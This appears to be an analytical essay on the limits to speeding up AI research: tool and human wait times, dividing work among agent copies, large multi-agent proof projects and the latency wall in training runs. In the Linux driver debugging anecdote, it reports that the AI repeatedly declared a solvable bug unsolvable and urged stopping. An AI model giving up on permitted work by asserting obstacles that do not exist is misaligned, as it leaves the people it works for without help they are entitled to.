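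In the logs of real coding, tools took about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's answer. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the distances of galaxies. These tasks usually meant finding and running a specialised model. Tools took 54 to 73% of the time, depending on which language model the agent used.

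The table shows how much faster whole tasks would finish, given these shares, if all the model's time shrank 14-fold. This assumption overstates the speedup because the delay before the first token would shrink less.

| Work | Share of time spent on tools | Speed-up of the task | Limit with instant generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (calculated above, all untouched time) | 11.5% | 5.6 | 8.7 |
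| Database tasks (Bai) | 16% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Web research (Bai) | 37% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Daily coding (Zhu) | 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Scientific tasks (Wiedmann) | 54–73% | 1.3–1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |

Of these tasks, the scientific ones are the closest to AI research, and they gain the least. Their time limits of 5 to 20 minutes also ruled out long experiments. *AutoRAGBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours and one GPU to build a system that finds documents to answer questions. The agents improved their systems by testing and revising them, so each revision had to wait for test results. In 72 of 77 builds with comparable scores, a later version scored at least one point higher than the first.

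Tool time is spread unevenly across requests, which averages hide. In the coding logs, the median request involved 29 seconds of generation and a third of a second of tool use, so a typical short request would get almost the full benefit of faster generation. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Yu and colleagues examined much longer coding runs, in which Claude and Codex agents took an average of 242 rounds and tools ran for 9,315 seconds per run, more than two and a half hours.

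The measured benefit of faster generation also depends on whether start-up time is counted. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting each agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48% of the total time on software tasks, tools took 13 to 24%, and the model took only 40 to 45%. An operator who keeps workspaces ready could avoid most of the start-up time.

### Reboots and overnight experiments

In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI to track down a fault in an Intel graphics card driver that left the computer showing only a black screen. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug*, the driver rounded up the address where the card's reserved memory began, so it handed out some of that memory as free space. The fix changed one line to round down instead. Finding it took 18 restarts of the machine and 24 patches that added debugging information.

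In his note on the fix, which Willison (2026) quotes, Torvalds called the work a "debug session from hell". He credited the AI with much of the grunt-work, but said that it several times declared the problem unsolvable and suggested writing a report instead. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, points out that faster decoding doesn't make a computer restart faster. If each restart and check took three minutes, for example, 18 of them would take 54 minutes at any token speed. Torvalds also had to keep the search going when the AI gave up. A faster copy would have been just as ready to give up, and would have reached the wrong conclusion sooner.

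OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. The company gives no timings. The claim is plausible for experiments that consist largely of running a language model, such as testing it on a set of problems, because faster generation shortens the experiment as well as the thinking about it. Faster generation does not shorten a training run that needs eight hours on a given set of chips.

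AI research may therefore gain more than the table suggests, because many of its tools are language models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the agents used a small language model to check their systems' answers. But running experiments faster also takes hardware, and a laboratory's supply is limited.

### Waiting for people

Waiting for the user can take longer than waiting for any tool. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, it took up 92% of the time that sessions were open, partly because people left sessions open overnight. If each gap is capped at an hour, the user's share falls to 64%, and generation takes 14.5%. Instant generation would then make the whole session 1.17 times as fast.

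Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied what happens to the extra code that AI helps to write. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended.

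| Measure of output | After adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The paper attributes the difference to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between work arriving from one stage and human effort at the next. This is low, which means that more incoming work can't easily make up for a shortage of human effort.

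A single stage with equal weights on the two inputs shows how strong this effect is. Let A be the amount of work arriving and H the human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to

output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling A raises output by 21%, but no increase in A can raise it by more than 26%. A second stage of the same kind would lower that maximum to 10%. Hiring more reviewers would help, as would a system that could do the reviewing.

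The study doesn't measure faster token generation, and its figures don't transfer directly to an AI laboratory. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain many more improvements than the last. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but their total use did not. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet. A company that trusted AI agents enough to let them write, review and release its software would remove many of the human delays.

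### How far can the waits shrink?

Many tools are slow because nobody had much reason to make them faster. When OpenAI prepared a coding model that ran at about 1,000 tokens per second, up from 65 for its earlier models, the software that handled each request became the bottleneck because it reprocessed the whole conversation in every round. Engineers opened a lasting connection to each agent and kept the earlier conversation in memory, so the software had to process only what was new. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that this and related changes cut the overhead per round trip by 80%. Yu and Nathan say the changes made whole agent loops 40% faster.

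The same approach works on builds. *CodeReel* (2026) describes a tool for agents that make videos by writing code. After each edit, the tool reuses unchanged frames instead of rendering the whole video again. Agents spent about 30% less time waiting for builds, and whole sessions became about 16% shorter.

Faster tools matter most once generation is fast. If tools take 60% of a task's time, generating 14 times faster speeds up the whole task 1.6 times. Also halving the tool time raises the speedup to 3 times, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 11 times. AI agents can do some of the work of speeding up tools themselves. This work removes waits caused by inefficient software, such as slow builds and repeated processing, but it can't make a cell culture grow faster.

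Another approach is to overlap the waits. Calling tools in parallel saved only 54 of the 9,315 seconds in the long coding runs, because agents rarely request several tools at once. They normally decide on the next call only after reading the last result. But the next call doesn't always depend on that result. In one stretch of six calls that Yu and colleagues examined, the longest chain of dependent calls was four. Software can therefore guess the next call and start it early. Bai and colleagues have the model predict its own tool call soon after it starts thinking, then run that call while the model continues. If the final call matches the prediction, the result is already there. This cut the median time on a set of web-search tasks by 10%.

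Running tools while the model thinks saves less time as thinking gets faster. In the web-research example, perfect prediction at the original speed would let all the tool time overlap with thinking, and the task would finish 1.58 times as fast. After a 14-fold increase in generation speed, thinking would take only about 5% of the original task time, while tools would still take 37%. Most of the tool time could then no longer overlap with thinking, so perfect overlap would make the task only about 12% faster.

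TomasuLLM avoids this limit by overlapping tool calls. It predicts the next call and its result, then uses that result to predict the call after that. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the workspace. The software accepts a result only if the agent actually makes that call and the files the call used have not changed. This made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of coding tasks. The method can remove waits for reading files, checking syntax and running tests on existing code. It can't run a predicted edit in advance, because the edit depends on what the agent has just read, and a test that needs a restarted program has to wait for the restart. Torvalds's session had the same structure, if each patch depended on what the previous restart had revealed.

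Simulation can replace a slow physical test with a calculation, as in Trammell's example of a simulated production line. It helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate about what is being tested. A simulated graphics card would have exposed Torvalds's bug only if it reserved memory the way the real one does. For new materials or drugs, someone would first have to run enough experiments to build and check the simulator. TomasuLLM uses the same idea on a small scale when it predicts a tool's results, and it still runs the real tool before it accepts anything.

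An agent can also use its extra speed to think more before each tool call, and so need fewer calls. Yuan and colleagues found some support for this. On data-analysis tasks, one open model averaged 18 rounds when it reasoned before acting and 109 when it didn't. Much of that difference arose because the model kept retrying failed edits when it didn't reason, so the usual saving is probably far smaller. In the science tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer than half as many tool calls as the largest open model and finished sooner, but scored slightly lower. Better judgement can eliminate unnecessary experiments but doesn't shorten the necessary ones.

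Finally, an agent can work on something else while it waits, which reduces idle time but doesn't shorten the wait. If a test takes an hour and the next step depends on it, that step can't begin for an hour, however much other work the agent finishes. Switching tasks therefore makes a project finish sooner only if the other work is part of that project and would otherwise have delayed it.

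## Dividing work among many copies

While one agent waits for a test to finish, another can work on a different part of the project. A laboratory with enough chips could put thousands of copies on the same project, but how much sooner they finish depends first on how far the problem can be divided. Some problems split into almost any number of pieces, while others have no known method of solution that avoids a long series of steps, each depending on the one before.

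### Parallel and serial problems

Adding a million numbers is easy to divide among many workers. Half a million workers can each add one pair, then a quarter of a million can each add two of those results, and so on. The list halves in each round, so the team has the total after 20 rounds, whereas one worker needs 999,999 additions. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NC. A problem with input size n is in NC if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than some power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than some power of n.

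The class P contains every problem that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n. P includes all of NC, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Nobody knows whether any problem in P lies outside NC. The most likely candidates are the P-complete problems, such as working out the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. The obvious method works through the circuit layer by layer, so a circuit a million layers deep takes a million rounds, however many workers there are. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that a fast parallel program can turn any problem in P into a circuit of this kind, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would provide one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

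Extra workers can still help a great deal with a P-complete problem. The standard way to solve simultaneous equations eliminates one unknown at a time, each time using the row with the largest coefficient. Predicting which rows it will use is P-complete. Yet for 1,000 equations, the method takes about 670 million arithmetic operations in only about 1,000 successive eliminations, so hundreds of thousands of workers could be busy at once. The equations can also be solved by a method in NC, which László Csanky published in 1976, so the problem is not inherently serial even though the standard method is. Csanky's method needs far more processors and is badly affected by rounding errors.

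### Serial steps in a language model

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps in a forward pass hardly grows with the size of the problem. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the numbers inside the model have limited precision, a single pass can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can. These computations all lie within NC, so if NC and P are different, no such transformer can evaluate arbitrarily large circuits in one pass, however wide its layers are.

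Written reasoning removes this limit. A model can evaluate a circuit by writing down the value of each gate in turn and using those values to compute later gates. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may grow as a power of the input length.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* extends these results to practice, arguing that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. It proves two narrower results: diffusion models have limited serial capacity despite their many passes, and some problems that involve a series of decisions under uncertainty require serial computation to make good decisions. If the first result carries over to diffusion language models, their speed would come with shallower reasoning.

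The general claim is still a hypothesis. Results about P-completeness concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. A laboratory faces particular problems of a fixed size and can often accept an approximate answer. People may also find equally useful versions of a task that are less serial. But if a task needs a long chain of written steps, only a faster copy can finish it sooner.

### Many attempts at one problem

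The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

If each attempt has a probability q = 1% of success, 100 copies trying once each have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 copies have a 95% chance. A single copy trying repeatedly would need 100 attempts on average, so a large team can get the answer up to about 100 times sooner. In general the speedup can't exceed 1/q, so this method is most valuable for problems that a copy rarely solves.

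The formula overstates the gain if it uses an average q for problems of unequal difficulty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where an open model tried to repair faults in real software. One attempt at each fault repaired 15.9% of them. If every fault had been equally hard, 30 attempts at each would have repaired more than 99%, but 250 attempts repaired only 56% because the model had almost no chance on many of the faults.

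Those researchers could count a repair as soon as one attempt passed the software's tests. Without such a check, someone has to choose among the answers, often by taking the most frequent one. The table shows how this method works for a question with two possible answers.

| Copies | Majority is right, if each copy is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each copy is right 40% of the time | At least one copy is right, at 40% |
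|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | nearly 100% |

As more copies vote on a question, the winning answer settles on the one the model gives most often. Voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Brown and colleagues found this pattern in school mathematics problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for over 95% of the problems, but voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

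Voting also works less well when copies make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, then N votes carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent voters, and no number of copies can be worth more than that. Copies of one model share their training, so a substantial correlation seems likely unless the operator gives them different information or asks them to try different approaches.

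Even a good check limits the benefit of running more copies if it sometimes passes wrong answers. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the check passes all of these but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half the answers that pass will then be wrong, whether there are a hundred attempts or a million. A proof checker almost never passes a wrong proof, but a short, noisy experiment could often pass a new training method that doesn't work.

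### Experiments on teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task and exchange results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with one another.
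- A hybrid team has a lead agent and some discussion among the others.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, with the same tools and prompts. Each team had at most four agents, which split roughly the same total number of reasoning rounds that a single agent received. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and how much the worst and best kinds of team changed it.

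| Tasks | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse). The financial tasks were easy to divide, since one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could make an object in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, though only the third agent's work was necessary. Their discussion used up rounds they needed for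 planning.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so teamwork may add little to a model that already does its job well. However, they used models from 2025 and tried only 20 tasks per combination in two of the six sets. They also tested whether dividing a fixed budget produces better answers. A laboratory in a hurry would instead increase the budget to finish sooner, and this design can't show how much time that would save.

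*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests larger teams on building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose. Beyond eight, total tokens grew faster than the team did, as one would expect if coordination overhead grows as Gunther's law describes. But tokens measure how much computation the work takes, and a larger team can use many more of them and still finish earlier.

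### What agents spend on coordination

Every new copy has to learn about the job before it can contribute. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, measured this with agents writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One agent took 17.3 hours to prove a set of 21 theorems in a single long session. When the agent started a new session for each theorem, the work took 23.6 hours and used 22% more tokens, because the agent had to work out the notation, assumptions and earlier results again each time. Separate copies would also have to repeat this work, though they could do it simultaneously.

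Agents also have to tell one another what they have found, and a short message leaves out most of what the sender knows. Kim and colleagues estimate that, for the same performance, teams need between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Independent teams, which exchange no messages, need the fewest, and hybrid teams need the most. But independent teams had the lowest average success rate, 37% against 47% for single agents, partly because no agent could catch another's mistakes.

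The team then has to merge its work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. The work divided well while each agent could pick a different failing test. But building Linux was one large task, so the agents all ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini made the job divisible again with a new test in which an existing compiler built most of Linux and each agent looked for faults in a different set of files.

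### Why formal proofs divide so well

In Lean, an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that relies on this. An agent that wants to split a claim must first show in Lean that the smaller claims together imply the original. Other agents can then prove the smaller claims at the same time, and once all of them are proved, so is the original.

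This matters because finished proofs contain very long chains. Nie and colleagues translated part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Their proof of one major component has 30,298 theorems and definitions. Half of these sit at most two steps above the bottom of the structure, but the longest chain contains 459. If work on each item could start only after those below it were complete, and all items took equally long, no team could finish more than 66 times as fast as one agent. Agents can avoid much of that wait by working ahead, since they need only the wording of an earlier result.

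Other work seldom has these advantages. Two changes to a training program might each help alone but do harm together, and only another experiment would reveal it. Even Lean, which can confirm that a proof is valid, can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In a small test by Nie and colleagues, agents translated only six of ten items correctly when no other agent reviewed their translations. With a reviewing agent that had learned from earlier failures, they translated all ten correctly.

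### Four large projects

The largest recorded uses of many copies come from mathematics in 2026, and the easiest to divide was a collection of separate problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that October in *New Math from OpenAI*. According to Retraction Watch, the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. Twice as many chips could cover twice as many problems in the same time, without coordination. Gustafson's law describes this kind of gain, which doesn't produce any single answer sooner.

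The other three projects each aimed at one theorem. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days, wrote about 6 billion tokens and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used the platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to let agents build on and reuse one another's proofs. The platform maps which statements depend on which, so an agent can always find a piece that is ready to work on. Keeping each proof in its own file prevents the overwriting that troubled Carlini's team.

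The day-by-day record in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows agents working ahead. By the ninth day they had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, but that part still depended on one unproved result. Two of the deepest parts were finished only in the last minute of the run, when an agent proved the final open statement and so completed the proof of everything that depended on it. More agents would have helped near the end only if the remaining work could have been divided.

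Agents that work ahead can also build on statements that turn out to be false. To prevent this, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only argued about. Copies of the same model can evidently catch some of each other's errors when they approach a question differently.

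Axiom Math, an AI company, finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in October. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The published proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents started from a plan with 108 milestones, drawn from 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues made the plan public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

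So people had already divided the problem over several decades before any agent started. The Fermat team also followed a known proof. Both projects show that agents can do a very large job in parallel once someone has identified its parts, though the agents still had to fill in many missing steps. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, including one that required proving a major theorem a different way.

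The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. There was no known solution to follow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents reached the answer 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

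OpenAI's agents probably spent less than 100 years of agent time on Navier–Stokes, which is the total for 10,000 agents running for 88 hours. OpenAI first spread its agents over several famous problems. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to solve a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. If the Euler work started at the same time as the other work, about 38 hours remained, or 43 years of agent time for 10,000 agents.

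In this search, OpenAI asked separate groups to prove different versions of the problem, some showing that the flow stays smooth and others that it breaks down. It also encouraged them to try different approaches, which should make their errors less correlated. Later, it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas and gave them back to the groups. Many agents could work at once within each stage, but they couldn't use the Euler solution until it was found, and no one could combine the groups' results until the groups had produced them.

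The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. That is a far lower rate than in the small teams that Kim and colleagues tested, and a group of this size probably couldn't sustain a much higher one. If messages averaged 100 tokens and every agent read all of them, each agent would read 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as it wrote.

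### The same job with a different number of agents

None of these four projects reports how long the same job would have taken with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much the extra copies helped. The closest comparison is a second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Martin and colleagues produced with 1,000 agents in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). They first ran the agents on one shared machine, but more than half of their 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they were short of memory, disk space or processing power. With a separate virtual machine for each agent and a shared database for claiming tasks, 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team.

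Much of that gain came from needing only a third as many tokens, not from having more agents. The agents ran a later model, and the researchers gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The other factor of three came from the team's combined speed, about 19,000 tokens per second against 6,000 for the first team. But the second team was at least ten times as large, and each of its agents wrote only about 19 tokens per second on average, roughly a third of the standard speed of a leading model. The agents probably spent most of their time waiting for Lean to check their work or for something useful to do.

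Nie and colleagues compared sequential and parallel work on a smaller theorem from the classification, using the same model and starting material. Agents working one at a time took 51.4 hours. Up to ten working at once took 12.3 hours, which is 4.2 times as fast, but used 46% more tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens were text the agents read, since output rose by only 19%. If ten agents were available throughout, Amdahl's law gives a serial fraction of about 15%, which would limit the speedup to 6.5 times with any number of agents. The limit should be higher for a larger proof, which has more branches to work on at once. However, the conditions in this test were favorable, because checking was perfect and the agents were given correct statements in advance.

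## Training the next model on more chips

A thousand copies of a model may finish a proof sooner than ten, but none of them is more capable, because they all run on the same weights. To get a substantially better model, a developer has to train one. A takeoff therefore needs a series of training runs, each made up of sequential steps that more chips can shorten only up to a point.

### What happens in a training step

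Most of the arithmetic in training has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each step, the chips run the model on a batch of text, measured in tokens, and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Finally, they adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

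Each training step uses the weights adjusted by the previous step, so it can't begin until that step ends. A run on D tokens in batches of b tokens takes D/b steps. For example, a run on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 3.75 million steps.

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways to divide a training step among chips. They argue that these cover every way to divide the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work.

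| Method | What each group of chips does | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Runs the whole model on part of the batch | The gradient for every weight, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Holds a slice of each weight matrix | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Holds some of the layers | One list of numbers per token, when the token moves to another group's layers |
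| Expert parallelism | Holds some of the experts in a mixture of experts | One list of numbers per token, when its next expert is on another chip |

Tensor parallelism usually moves the most data and needs frequent all-reduces, so operators try to keep it within fast-linked groups of chips. Data parallelism needs only one all-reduce per step, but it is large. Each group receives up to two numbers per weight, or about 4 terabytes per step for a model with a trillion two-byte weights.

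Pipeline parallelism moves little data but can leave chips idle. If eight groups each hold an eighth of the layers and the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one group works at a time. Operators therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces and send them through one behind another. With s groups, the idle share is

(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

With eight groups and 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time. A newer schedule fills this idle time by postponing part of the backward calculation, but it needs at least 2s − 1 pieces for s groups.

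Data and pipeline parallelism both cut up the batch, so they work better with large batches.

### The critical batch size

A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the text. Larger batches give better estimates, which allow bigger adjustments and fewer steps. Once the estimate is good, however, improving it further hardly helps. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 that the improvement from one step is roughly

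largest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)

where b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. The number of steps is then proportional to 1 + B/b. The number of tokens, which is the number of steps times b, is proportional to b + B. The table assumes that B stays the same throughout the run.

| Batch size as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens processed, relative to the minimum |
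|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to 16 times that size would cut the number of training steps by less than half but take more than eight times as much computing.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. How fast it grows is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a million times more compute would allow batches ten times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported a cube root in 2024, in which case the same increase would allow batches a hundred times as large.

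### The latency wall

A training run has to satisfy a simple condition:

shortest step time × number of steps ≤ length of the run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with 100 layers, each with two large matrix multiplications. A training step goes forwards and then backwards through all the layers, which takes at least 400 multiplications in sequence. Each takes about 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. About half of that is the minimum time for any multiplication on a chip, and the rest is the delay in passing messages between chips. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

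Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model would train on 8.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. A common rule calls for about 20 tokens per weight, so the model would have 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, which gives

6 × 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 2.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP

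Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months. This limit is known as the latency wall.

With more steps, a run can use more tokens and a proportionally larger model, so the limit on training compute rises with the square of the number of steps. Tripling the run to nine months raises the limit ninefold. Doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers or halving the delay per multiplication each raises it fourfold. Errors in the assumptions are squared too, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In 2024, Epoch AI gave a range of 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP for the limit.

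Newer hardware and software raise the wall somewhat. If messages took 2.4 microseconds, as in the fastest all-reduces that Shen and colleagues measured, each multiplication would take about 7 microseconds and the wall would rise to about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup>. But they measured only four chips in one fast-linked group, and a run of this size would need many millions.

### Efficiency falls before the wall

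As a training run is spread over more chips, each chip spends a larger share of its time moving data, long before the run reaches its scaling limit. Suppose each chip multiplies two square blocks of numbers with side d. The arithmetic grows as d³, but the data to read and write grows only as d². With eight times as many chips, each side halves, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs blocks about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy.

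Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that training uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs to find the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The table gives their results for models that use all their weights for every token.

| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with their standard network | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
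| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| All chips linked as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Standard network, with DeepSeek's rule for batch size | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

Batch size matters more than any of the hardware improvements, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's rule rather optimistic. They estimate 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> for mixtures of experts with standard H100s.

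Beyond the efficient range, extra chips still shorten a run, but by less. The paper suggests that utilisation would typically fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would make training about five times as fast. At the latency wall, more chips would not make training any faster.

### How short could a run be?

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, and later runs have probably been larger. Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that the largest pretraining runs will use 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028 and 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2031. By that estimate, the largest runs of 2026 are about 15 times smaller than the efficient limit for H100s and thousands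 of times smaller than the wall.

During a takeoff, developers would want to finish training runs of a given size sooner. The maximum compute of a run grows with the square of its length, so the minimum length grows with the square root of the compute. The table applies this rule to the limits for H100s.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Shortest efficient run | Shortest run with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|
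| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> (GPT-4) | 3 days | 2 hours |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4) | 14 days | 10 hours |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> (largest of 2026, by Nesov's estimate) | 23 days | 16 hours |
| 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> (Epoch AI's projection for 2030) | 9 months | 8 days |

For now, the supply of chips is a tighter limit than delay. Finishing 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 23 days would take 1.4 million H100s if each ran at 450 trillion FLOP per second, a rate Meta has achieved in a large run. That many H100s would equal most of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 16-hour run would take more than 20 million, even if every chip ran at full speed.

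Extra chips can also train several models at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Running them in parallel helps a laboratory compare many designs, but it doesn't produce 225 successive models.

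Longer runs raise the wall, but developers have a reason to keep runs short. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer who starts later can use better methods and chips. If these together improve at rate g, a run of length t that has to end on a fixed date achieves a result proportional to

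t × e<sup>−gt</sup>

This is largest when t = 1/g. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips give about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 per year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month, and the wall would fall to a ninth of its three-month level, which is still about 2,000 times the size of Nesov's largest run of 2026.

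### Failures in large runs

Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3 405B is the best-known example of large-scale training. It took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on about 16,000 H100s over 72 days, according to Epoch AI. Those chips could have done 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time at their full 16-bit rate, so average utilisation was about 40%. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

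Training normally stops whenever a chip fails, because every chip has to contribute to every step. The operator replaces the faulty part and restarts all the chips from the last saved copy of the weights. Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting up the connections between Meta's chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger scale took up to ten minutes.

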